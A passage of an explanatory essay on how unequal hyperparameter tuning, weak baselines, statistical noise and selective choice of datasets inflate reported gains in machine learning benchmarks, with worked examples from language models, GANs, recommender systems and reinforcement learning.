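Suppose two methods for identifying birds are equally good. With randomly chosen settings, each scores 90% on average, and its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Researchers usually report only the best of their trials, and the best score rises with the number of trials.

| Trials | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.00% |
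| 5 | 90.58% |
| 20 | 90.93% |
| 50 | 91.12% |
| 100 | 91.25% |
| 1,000 | 91.62% |

The best of 5 trials is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 is expected to be 2.51 above. If authors try 100 settings for their own method and 5 for the old one, their method should lead by about 0.67 points even if the two are equally good. The new method in the invented bird table led method B by 0.8 points.

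The new method will also win about 95% of the time (100 ÷ 105), because the highest of the 105 scores is equally likely to come from any trial and 100 of the trials belong to the new method. Even if a better method always won, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.95, or 1.05, so a win would raise a 30% chance that the new method is better to just 31%. An old method that was half a point better on average would still be expected to lose by 0.17 points.

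Results vary between trials partly because of luck, such as the random seed, and partly because some settings suit the problem better. Tuning on separate examples, as Salzberg recommended, removes some of the luck but not the advantage of a better setting, which makes the program more accurate on new photographs too. The new idea should not get credit for an improvement that the old method would also have shown after 100 trials.

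Researchers spend months getting their own method to work and learn something about its settings from each failed version, but they may run the old method's published code only once.

### Reporting a curve instead of one score

Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that authors report the best score they would expect at each tuning budget. If the authors chose their settings at random, they can calculate this from trials they have already run:

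1. For each score v, find the share of trials that scored v or less. This estimates the probability P(V ≤ v) that one new trial would do so.
2. Raise that share to the power n, which gives the chance that n new trials would all score v or less.
3. Use these chances to find how likely each score is to be the best of n, and average the scores with those weights.

As a formula,

expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

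Suppose three trials scored 88, 90 and 92. With a budget of two trials, the best score is 92 with probability 5/9, 90 with probability 3/9 and 88 with probability 1/9, so the expected best is 90.9.

In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), Tang, Lee and colleagues proved that this estimate is too low on average, because the formula can count the same trial twice. They recommended averaging the best scores from sets of different trials. The three possible pairs here have best scores of 90, 92 and 92, which average 91.3. In one of their simulations with 25 trials, the original formula's error put the weaker of two networks ahead at budgets of 20 or more.

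The curves show that the winner can depend on the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of two programs that sort film reviews into five grades. One used logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted word counts, and the other used a convolutional neural network. The best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than about 10 trials, and the network had the higher one after that, so an author could have honestly reported either method as the winner.

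They also estimated how much tuning it took to reach published results. For a well-known question-answering program, the expected score reached the published one only after 55 random trials, which took about 18 days on a graphics processor. Its developers had not reported how they tuned it, which was normal. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from the 2018 EMNLP conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range of settings searched.

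A reader who knows the budgets can still learn something from an unequal comparison. If the method with less tuning wins, tuning it more would not have reversed the result, but if the other method wins, the cause may be the method, the tuning or both. Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee fairness, because researchers who know an old method well may search a narrower and better range of settings for it. Dodge and colleagues therefore asked researchers to report what they had done, and did not prescribe one fair budget.

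### An old language model catches up

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tested three designs for a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. The oldest was the LSTM, a network from 1997 that carries a memory from word to word. The other two, both from 2016, were the recurrent highway network and a design found by a computer search through thousands of candidates. These newer designs had beaten the LSTM in the papers that introduced them.

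Melis and colleagues gave the designs the same number of adjustable values and largely the same supporting techniques, then used an automatic tuner to choose the settings for each, which took about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. The scores below are perplexities on the Penn Treebank benchmark. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

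| Design | Published score at a similar size | Score after the new tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Computer-designed network | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first. Changing only the random seed moved scores by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues considered a gap of 1.0 reliable, so both of the LSTM's leads are reliable by that standard. All three designs improved, but the LSTM gained almost 11 points and the highway network about 3. They thought the highway network most likely gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly.

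The LSTM also did best on Wikitext-2, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles. Earlier papers had borrowed settings from another dataset, and Melis and colleagues measured how much this worsens performance. An LSTM with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3, which improved to 65.9 with settings tuned for Wikitext-2. On a third benchmark the three designs were almost level, and none matched the published record, probably because the researchers trained them for only about a tenth as long. The results are therefore good evidence against the claims that the new designs beat the LSTM, but weaker evidence that the LSTM is the best of the three.

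A separate group reached the same conclusion at about the same time. In *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, Merity and colleagues (2017) tuned a plain LSTM with different code and a different training procedure, and its perplexity on the Penn Treebank was about a point lower still.

### Seven ways to generate a picture

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, one that makes pictures and one that tries to tell them from real ones. After the first GANs in 2014, researchers proposed many new formulas for scoring the two networks during training. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven versions on four datasets, with almost the same network in each. They tried 100 random settings for every version on every dataset, then trained the best setting 50 more times with different seeds. Repeating the experiments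 would take one graphics processor almost seven years.

These are the average FID scores of four versions. FID measures how much the statistics of the generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Version | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2014) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
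| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

WGAN GP was the best of the seven versions on faces and the worst on digits, so an author could make it look excellent or poor by choosing the dataset. The number of tuning trials mattered as much, since a weaker version given many trials could beat a stronger one given few. When every version had only a few trials, the differences between them were not statistically significant.

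Lucic and colleagues concluded that no version consistently beat the original, but their results show slightly more progress than that suggests. WGAN had a better average than the original on all four datasets, although its lead on digits was far too small to mean anything. Lucic and colleagues also warned that larger networks and harder pictures might reveal differences that their experiment could not.

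### Recommending the most popular items

Unequal tuning can damage a whole field if each new method is compared only with the last one. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, looked for this problem in recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or articles. They found 18 papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed neural networks for the task, and got the methods from 7 of them running with the authors' code and data.

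They ran each neural method with the best settings reported in its original paper and compared it with several simple methods. Most of the simple methods recommend items that people with similar tastes liked, or items similar to those the user already likes. An automatic search tried 35 settings for each simple method. Six of the seven neural methods often lost to at least one simple method.

The most embarrassing result came from Epinions, a dataset of product reviews. The test hides one item that each user liked and checks whether the program includes it among five suggestions. One of the neural methods did so for 42% of users. Suggesting the same popular items to everyone worked for 54%, but the paper that introduced the neural method did not include that comparison.

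Two of the other methods show how new systems can beat recent ones without improving on older, simpler methods. A network from 2017 always beat one from 2015, as its paper had reported, but in most of the tests neither was better than the best simple method. Another of the seven had become a popular baseline for later papers, although it lost to simple methods on one dataset and to a linear method from 2011 on the other. A later method that beat this network could still be worse than the linear method. Armstrong and colleagues had found the same pattern in text retrieval ten years earlier.

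In two of the papers, the code also used the test results to decide when to stop training, which gave the new method another unfair advantage besides the tuning. In the longer follow-up by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, simple methods beat 11 of the 12 neural methods that the team could reproduce.

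### Changes to the transformer

In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the kind of network behind most later language models. Other researchers soon proposed dozens of changes to it, but few people adopted them. To find out why, Narang, Fedus and colleagues built more than 40 variants in one code base and tested them on translation, summarising, answering questions and other language tasks (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021).

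Most variants brought no meaningful improvement. Most of the exceptions were small changes, made the network larger or slower, or had first been developed in the same code base. The last group suggests that some gains depend on details of the surrounding code that don't appear in any paper.

Unlike the LSTM comparison, this experiment did not tune each variant separately. Narang and colleagues kept the settings fixed, except for a few variants that needed another training procedure. Fixed settings favour the standard network, because researchers had spent years finding settings that suit it. The team answered that a really useful change should work without special settings. They also tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer, and only two improved on their first attempt. With the better of the two, tuning closed about 60% of the gap to the standard network.

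Another possible explanation was that the team had built the variants wrongly. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the team's version was correct.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the comparison with 19 other changes and networks more than five times as large, again with fixed settings. The standard network averaged 48.3% on 12 language tests. Six changes seemed to help, but only two gains remained significant after a correction for the number of statistical tests. One of the two, HybridNorm, failed in all three attempts to train it in a network of 3 billion adjustable values. The other, Softpick, raised the average by 0.9 points in the smaller network and also trained in the larger one.

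The correction may have hidden some smaller real gains. In the larger network, Zhao and colleagues finished training Softpick and six other promising variants, and all seven beat the standard network by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But they trained the standard network only once at that size, so if that run scored low by chance, all seven gains would look larger than they are.

### How widespread the fault is

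In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on how machine learning researchers evaluate their methods. These papers reported weak baselines in several fields. In text retrieval, a non-neural method from 2004 beat every neural method developed up to 2019. In predictions from patients' records, logistic regression matched complicated networks. In robot control, random search with a few small changes beat many learning methods.

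Sometimes the old method needed only newer training tricks. In 2018, a collection of such tricks raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, by four percentage points and put it ahead of designs that had been considered better.

Metric learning, which trains a network to place similar pictures close together, is another case. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave and colleagues, 2020) and papers by two other groups compared its methods under equal conditions. According to Liao and colleagues' summary, the best methods differed marginally at most. Newer papers had often used a better underlying network and tried more settings than the older papers they used for comparison.

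These reviews cannot show how common the fault is across all papers, because researchers are more likely to check fields they already distrust, and checks that confirm the original result are harder to publish. A count within one field gives a better idea. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) found 76 papers that claimed to beat standard numerical methods for simulating fluids. 60 of them used a weak baseline, such as a slow solver when a faster one existed.

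Newer fields have repeated the mistake:

- Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested procedures for adjusting a network during training. Inventors had claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, a descendant of Adam. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best were about 1.4 times as fast for small models and only 1.1 times as fast for the largest one tested.
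- Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, rechecked methods that use reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to improve models at mathematics. Under standard conditions, most gains were far smaller than the original papers had claimed.
- Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, studied sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to split a language model's internal signals into features that people can interpret. Simply asking the model in words changed its behaviour more effectively than adjusting those features did. For detecting a concept inside the model, subtracting one average signal from another worked better.

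### Gains that survived

A defender of benchmark papers can answer that good ideas also pass these tests. Among the transformer variants, SwiGLU and GeGLU, two formulas for processing each word inside the network, improved results without slowing the network down. RMS normalisation, a simpler way to rescale the signals between layers, improved results and made training faster. By 2026, SwiGLU and RMS normalisation were part of the standard network that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline. Mixture-of-experts networks, which have many more adjustable values but use only some of them for each word, also did better in the study by Narang and colleagues.

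The seventh recommender, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%. Its advantage over the tuned linear method from 2011 was less clear. On a dataset of Netflix ratings, Mult-VAE's first 20 suggestions included 26.3% of the films that people liked, against 25.5% for the linear method. The two scored about the same on a measure that also rewards putting those films nearer the top of the list. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues called this progress partial.

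In reinforcement learning, PPO had replaced an older method, TRPO. PPO's published code also contained several small refinements, such as rescaling the rewards, and Liao and colleagues report that these improved the results more than the change of method did. PPO still beat TRPO when both methods had the refinements and when neither did. Its inventors were right that it was the better method, but a reader of their results table would have overestimated how much better it was.

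The gains that survive are often like this, real but smaller than first reported. Because some do survive, a failed comparison should not discredit a whole line of research. A field can produce many wins that don't hold up and a few useful changes in the same years, and it may be impossible to tell which are which from the original tables.

### Baselines built by a language model

Building a strong baseline takes time and skill, which is one reason authors neglect it. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, to build them. They chose 36 prediction tasks from papers published since 2024 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each paper had proposed a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) for a problem in the physical or life sciences. An earlier comparison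 in one of these fields had found that seven deep learning models for predicting how cells respond to genetic changes all failed to beat simple baselines.

The procedure, which the October 2026 study repeated five times for each task, was as follows:

1. The language model received the training data and the test examples without their answers.
2. It wrote one program, which could run for at most 30 minutes on ordinary processors and could not use networks that somebody had already trained.
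3. A separate program scored the predictions on the hidden answers.

To compare tasks with different measures, Ellington and colleagues calculated

baseline strength = (baseline − trivial) ÷ (deep learning − trivial)

where the trivial score comes from a fixed guess, such as always naming the most common class. If the guess scores 50%, the published model 90% and the automatic baseline 88%, the strength is 38 ÷ 40, or 95%.

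The median strength over the 36 tasks was 95.5%. The typical automatic baseline matched or beat the published model on 12 tasks. It recovered less than half of the gap on 6 others, so the published models were not all easy to replace. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions, and counting those as zero would lower the mean strength from 85.7% to 79.6%.

The baselines were "simple" only in a loose sense. Of the 157 programs that worked, 85 used large collections of decision trees and 47 used a software library for neural networks. The result shows that a general-purpose model could match the specialised one quickly and with little computing power, but it does not show that old methods would have been enough in all 12 cases.

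A more serious weakness is that the task's documentation often included the published score, which gave the language model a target. The model may also have been trained on the papers or the data. Ellington and colleagues ran a partial check on nine tasks with that documentation removed. The median strength was 88% when the language model had the text of the paper and 83% when it did not. It evidently did not need the paper's ideas to come close to the paper's result, although nine tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

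This comparison was also unequal, but it favored the published models, and Dodge and colleagues considered that kind of inequality informative. Researchers had probably worked on each published model for weeks or months, while each automatic baseline had one short run. When the baseline won anyway, its lack of tuning could not explain the result. In the other 24 tasks the published model stayed ahead, but its authors had not yet shown that it would beat an equally tuned rival.

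## From 2018: whether the reported gains exceed chance

Equal tuning keeps a method from winning just because it was tuned more, but the method can still win by luck. Two equally good programs will almost never get the same score, so one will lead. The lead may come from the particular questions in the test, chance events during training, or the datasets the authors happened to use. Researchers have measured the size of these effects and compared them with the gains that papers report.

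### Luck in the test questions

Suppose two language models answer the same 1,000 questions, and model A scores one percentage point higher than model B. The kind of comparison Salzberg recommended counts only the questions that exactly one model gets right. Suppose there are 60 of these. A's lead is 10 questions, so A got 35 of the 60 right and B got the other 25.

The standard error measures how much the difference between the two scores would typically change with a new set of questions. When the difference is small, it is close to

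standard error = √(share of questions on which exactly one model is right ÷ number of questions)

Here the standard error is √(0.06 ÷ 1,000), or 0.77 points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the one-point lead, from −0.5 to 2.5 points. Model A could be 2.5 points better than B or half a point worse, so the lead is weak evidence that A is better.

The same test would often miss a real improvement. Suppose A really is one point better. The measured lead has to reach about 1.5 points to be significant at the 5% level, and it would do so only about 25% of the time. This probability is called the test's power. Because smaller leads don't count as significant, the significant results would show an average lead of about 2 points, twice the true one. Raising the power to 80%, the level that researchers usually aim for, would take about 4,700 questions.

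In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues estimated the statistical power of widely used language benchmarks. They used earlier results to predict how often two strong models would agree, then calculated the smallest gain each benchmark could detect with 80% power.

| Test | Examples | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average gain in papers claiming a record (points) |
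|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (pronouns) | 147 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| RTE (inference) | 3,000 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

On the three smallest tests, the typical claimed gain was too small to detect reliably. The larger tests were big enough to detect the gains that papers had reported on them. Most of the papers had not run a significance test, so Card and colleagues predicted the results. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had enough statistical power and that about half would have been significant. They suggested that researchers consider no longer using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

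Experiments with human judges were often even weaker. In papers from the 2019 EMNLP conference, the most common design had three people rate each of about 100 texts. Card and colleagues calculated that, with the usual disagreement between raters, this design would reliably detect a difference only if the difference was at least a fifth of the rating scale.

### False claims in medical imaging

Tests in medical imaging are often small because labelled scans are expensive. In the papers that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed, the median test had 500 images for classification and only 62 for outlining structures. For each paper that gave the necessary figures, they calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the winner.

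| Probability that the runner-up is at least as good | Classification (43 papers) | Outlining (131 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
| Above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |

The calculation starts with no preference for either method, and the new method had the higher score, so the probability that a claim is false can never exceed 50%. Even at 30%, the new method is probably better. These figures therefore do not mean that 86% of the classification claims are false.

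The results also depend on an assumption about how often the two methods were right on the same images, which papers rarely report. Christodoulou and colleagues assumed that both were right on 67% of the images, a typical value from 12 other imaging tasks. This is impossible for accurate programs, since two programs with accuracies of 90% and 89%, for example, must both be right on at least 79% of the images. In such cases the calculation used the minimum possible value. But that value is correct only if the programs never get the same image wrong, and the ImageNet models shared many mistakes.

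This affects the most alarming figures. With 500 images and accuracies of 90% and 89%, the assumption gives a probability of about 31% that the runner-up is at least as good. If one program were right and the other wrong on only 5% of the images, the probability would be about 16%. The share of papers with a probability above 30% is therefore probably too high, but many papers would stay above 5% under a more realistic assumption. Christodoulou and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion when they assumed more agreement between the programs. Their calculation also leaves out luck in training and unequal tuning, both of which make false claims more likely.

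### Luck in the training run

A larger test cannot show whether a method would do as well if someone trained it again. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where early luck affects what the program tries next. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used the TRPO method to teach a simulated robot to run. They trained it ten times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. Chance alone made the two groups' learning curves differ, with a p-value of 0.0016.

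There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and the groups will differ much more in some than in others. The experiment therefore shows how far apart two groups can be, but not how far apart they usually are. Still, authors often relied on even fewer runs. Henderson and colleagues cite papers that averaged fewer than five runs, and others that reported only the best of several. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the papers they reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own.

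Five runs of each method are too few for most purposes. Suppose one method scores better than another on average, by one standard deviation of the scores from run to run. With five runs of each, a standard significance test would detect the difference less than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 17 runs of each.

The choice of code can change a method's score more than the choice of random seed. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on the running robot with the same settings, and the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. An author who used the weakest implementation as a baseline could report a large improvement over TRPO without having improved on the method.

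### Separating the sources of luck

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much different sources of chance affected results on five tasks, including image recognition, language and the binding of protein fragments. They varied one source at a time, 200 times, while keeping the others fixed. The selection of examples for training and testing caused the most variance. The random numbers from which a network starts generally caused less than half as much. Chance in the automatic search for good settings, which they repeated only 20 times, caused about as much variance as the starting numbers did.

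The average published improvement on these tasks was about twice the standard deviation of a single result. If two methods are equally good, the new one would lead by at least that much in about 8% of comparisons. This rate of false wins is fairly low, but it assumes that the authors made only one attempt. If any lead counts as a win, however small, the rate is 50%.

Averaging more runs helps less than one might expect when the runs share some of their luck. If an author trains a method 100 times on the same examples with the same settings, a lucky choice of either will raise all 100 scores. For k runs,

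variance of the average = V ÷ k + ρV × (k − 1) ÷ k

where V is the variance of one run and ρ is the correlation between runs. With more runs, the first part shrinks towards zero, but the second grows towards ρV. If ρ is 0.5, even a million runs are no better than two independent ones.

Researchers commonly vary only a model's initial weights between runs. In the experiments, even on the task where this worked best, averaging many such runs was only about as precise as averaging two fully independent ones. Repeating everything 100 times, including the search for settings, took 1,070 hours. Varying everything except the search took 21 hours and gave much better estimates than varying the initial weights alone.

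Bouthillier and colleagues then proposed a rule for deciding whether method A is better than method B:

1. Train both methods many times, with a new division of the data and new seeds each time.
2. Calculate the share of these paired runs in which A beats B. This estimates P(A > B), the probability that A wins a single comparison.
3. Work out a confidence interval for that probability.
4. Conclude that A is better only if the lower end is above 0.5, so that luck is an unlikely explanation, and the upper end is above 0.75, so that the advantage may be large enough to matter.

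If both methods' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about one standard deviation. Bouthillier and colleagues chose it because it worked well on all their tasks, but they regarded the exact threshold as a matter for the field to agree on. In simulations, the rule made these errors:

| Rule | Finds an improvement that isn't there | Misses a real improvement |
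|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Compare averages of 50 runs | under 5% | about 90% |
| Use P(A > B) from 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

The comparison of averages looks poor because it required a lead as large as the average published gain. Averaging 50 runs can detect much smaller leads, so a lower threshold based on the variation between runs would have missed far fewer improvements. The proposed rule is clearly better than comparing single runs, but its advantage over an ordinary significance test on the averages is less clear.

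### Thirty mathematics problems

Language models add another kind of luck, because they normally choose each word partly at random. The same trained model can therefore solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Hochlehnert and colleagues rechecked results on mathematical reasoning by running nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. The same model's score varied by up to 15 points on this test and by up to 13 on another with 40 problems.

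Other details had similar effects. Adjusting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, changed accuracy by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers changed it by up to 8. The papers that introduced such models had used different software and temperatures, and had averaged anywhere from 1 to 64 attempts.

Several groups had used reinforcement learning to improve a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All the gains that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured on AIME 2024 lay within the range of the original model's scores from run to run. A real gain of two points could easily lie within that range, because an average over many runs varies much less than a single run. But when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested these methods with repeated runs, they found few or no statistically significant gains.

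Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in the model's answers, but not in which 30 problems were chosen. Models trained by reinforcement learning did markedly worse on the 2025 edition of the same exam, which suggests that some were fitted too closely to the earlier problems. Gains from training on worked solutions held up better.

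### How the choice of tasks picks the winner

Even with unlimited questions and training runs, the result can depend on which tasks the authors include. Henderson and colleagues compared four methods on four simulated robots. Higher scores are better, but scores can be compared only within a row.

| Robot | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 1,255 | 3,043 |
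| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,965 | 2,715 |
| Walker | 1,582 | 2,285 | 3,072 | 2,926 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 214 | 107 |

DDPG was the best method on HalfCheetah and the worst on the other three tasks, while TRPO was the worst on HalfCheetah and the best on the others. An author who tested only HalfCheetah could truthfully report that DDPG scored four times as high as TRPO.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) found similar effects in benchmarks that combine several tasks. SuperGLUE averages the scores on eight language tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four of them, six of about 55 models came first at least once. Most choices also produced a different top three.

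These models were the transformer variants that Narang and colleagues had built, most of which were no real improvement on the standard network. When dozens of models are nearly equal, chance alone will often change which one ranks first. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to trust a narrow win on SuperGLUE, but it is weaker evidence that the tasks favour different designs.

Another benchmark, Long Range Arena, tests models on long inputs. The model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues examined separately, so a reader who needs a model for only one of those tasks would do better with a different model.

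Reviewers add to the effect by asking for results on the usual benchmarks. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, involve comparing two or more pieces of text, which suits transformers particularly well. Dehghani and colleagues think that a different but equally sensible set of tasks might have encouraged research on other kinds of network.

### Choosing datasets after seeing the results

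Authors who are free to choose their datasets can determine which method wins. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a deliberately useless idea. The archive contains series of measurements for programs to classify, and the idea was to delete the first quarter of each series before comparing it with others. This was no improvement over the whole archive, but it beat the ordinary method on each of 20 selected datasets.

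Selective reporting can make a new method look better than an equally good one. Suppose an author compares the two on 12 independent datasets, and each method has an even chance of leading on each dataset. The new method will lead on at least four datasets about 93% of the time. If the author reports only those four, the new method leads on every dataset in the paper. The likelihood ratio would be at most 1.08, so the result would be almost worthless as evidence.

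In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of datasets can improve a method's ranking. They ran 13 forecasting methods, old and new, on varied public datasets, such as retail sales and road traffic. Then they looked for the selection of datasets on which each method ranked highest. With four datasets, about as many as papers in the field usually report, 46% of the methods could come first and 77% could reach the top three. With three datasets, 92% could reach the top three.

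Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of picking the wrong winner by about 40%, but for 77% of the methods, it was still possible to choose six datasets that put that method in the top three. Two neural networks, Informer and TCN, could each come first on a chosen set of five datasets, although their ranks on single datasets ranged from first to last. ETS, an older statistical method, was more consistent and tied for the best median rank.

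Roque and colleagues show what authors could report, but not what they did. Authors may use four datasets because those are customary or because computing time is limited. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) suggests that researchers often make such choices after seeing results, but notes that readers cannot check. A paper that uses every dataset in an established collection avoids this doubt because its authors did not pick individual datasets.

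### Oh's three tests

Authors who report every task can still average the scores in a way that hides how uneven a lead is. Oh examined this on ten leaderboards, using the top 20 models on each, or 14 for forecasting. For every pair of models, Oh took the one with the better average and applied three tests:

- **Effect size:** Divide the average lead by the standard deviation of the leads on the individual tasks. The model fails if the result, known as Cohen's d, is 0.2 or less.
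- **Share of tasks won:** The model fails if it wins on 60% of the tasks or fewer.
- **Breakdown point:** Remove the tasks on which the model has its largest leads, one at a time, until it no longer has the better average. It fails if this takes 20% of the tasks or fewer.

Suppose a model leads by 10 points on two tasks and trails by 1 point on eight others. Its average lead is 1.2 points. The standard deviation of the leads is 4.6, so d is 0.26 and the model passes the first test. But it fails the other two tests, because it wins only 20% of the tasks and removing its two best tasks reverses the ranking.

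This is how often the real models failed:

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Effect size | Tasks won | Breakdown point | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% |
| Open ASR (speech) | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% |
| VBench (generated video) | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
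| TabArena, numbers | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

Oh's ten leaderboards come from seven sources, because three are parts of TabArena, a benchmark for data in tables, and two are error measures from TSFM-Bench, a forecasting benchmark. These five have the highest failure rates. The other five have failure rates between 39% and 54%, so the finding that more than half of all comparisons fail depends heavily on TabArena and TSFM-Bench.

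Failures were also more common among the top-ranked models, where authors claim records. On MMLU, 53% of pairs among the ten best models failed at least one test, compared with 20% of pairs among the best 60.

It is easy to read these rates as the share of leads that luck could explain, but the tests measure something else. They ask whether a lead is consistent across tasks, whereas the standard error tells how precisely the average is known. If the tasks are a random sample of all the tasks that matter, the two are related by

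average lead ÷ standard error = d × √(number of tasks)

With eight tasks and a d of 0.5, the lead is 1.4 standard errors, which luck could easily produce. With 57 tasks and a d of 0.3, it is 2.3 standard errors, which is usually enough for significance. Yet if the leads follow a bell curve, the first model passes all three of Oh's tests and the second fails the breakdown test. Under that assumption, a model wins more than 60% of the tasks when d is above about 0.25, and passes the breakdown test when d is above about 0.35. The three tests then amount to one test with three thresholds, and the breakdown threshold is the strictest.

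The same relation explains why more tasks did not reduce the failure rate. When Oh used only 7 of the 57 MMLU subjects, 30% of the pairs failed at least one test, compared with 39% for the full set. A larger sample shrinks the standard error, but a model that is strong in law and weak in chemistry remains just as inconsistent. Oh accepts that the tests cannot distinguish a varied benchmark from weak evidence, and doesn't want conferences to reject a claim for failing one of them.

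### When the average is enough

A model can therefore fail Oh's tests and still be better on average. The invented model with two large leads, for example, is the right choice for someone who will use it equally for all ten tasks. Oh considers the objection that engineers only want to know which model performs best on average, and agrees that average scores help them find good models. But an average can mislead a user with narrower needs, such as Oh's example of someone who picks a chemistry tutor by its overall MMLU score and gets a model that is weak in chemistry.

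Oh proposes writing "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of "state-of-the-art" when the lead is narrow or uneven. Authors could also report the share of tasks their system won, which requires no new experiments.

Someone who has to choose a model can also act on weaker evidence than someone who wants to learn whether an idea works. Model A's one-point lead on 1,000 questions was not significant. But if the engineer had no reason to favour either model beforehand, and neither had an advantage in tuning, there is about a 90% chance that A is better. Choosing A is sensible, and if the choice is wrong, the engineer will probably lose less than a point of accuracy. Researchers who build on A's new idea because of the same lead may lose months of work if the lead was due to chance.

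## From 2019: language models and what their scores measure

Every team in the ImageNet contest trained on the same 1.2 million photographs, so no team could win by having better data. In the 2010s, researchers also used the same training examples to adapt each language model to a given benchmark. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, which had learned to predict the next word from millions of web pages, and tested it on benchmarks without adapting it to any of them. Developers of language models now choose their own training text, often keep it secret, and compare the finished models on dozens of tests.

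One language model may beat another because it uses a new method, is a larger network, or was trained on more or better text, on questions similar to those in the test, or on the test questions themselves. Even when both models took the same test under the same rules, a reader cannot tell from the scores which of these causes made the difference.

### Practising for the exam

A developer can prepare a model for a test without using any of its questions, for example by adding exam-style questions to the training text or choosing the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They don't consider it cheating, but wanted to know how much recent progress it explained.

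They ran 56 models on two popular benchmarks, MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. Newer models often had more computing power behind them, so the researchers estimated the computation that went into each one:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

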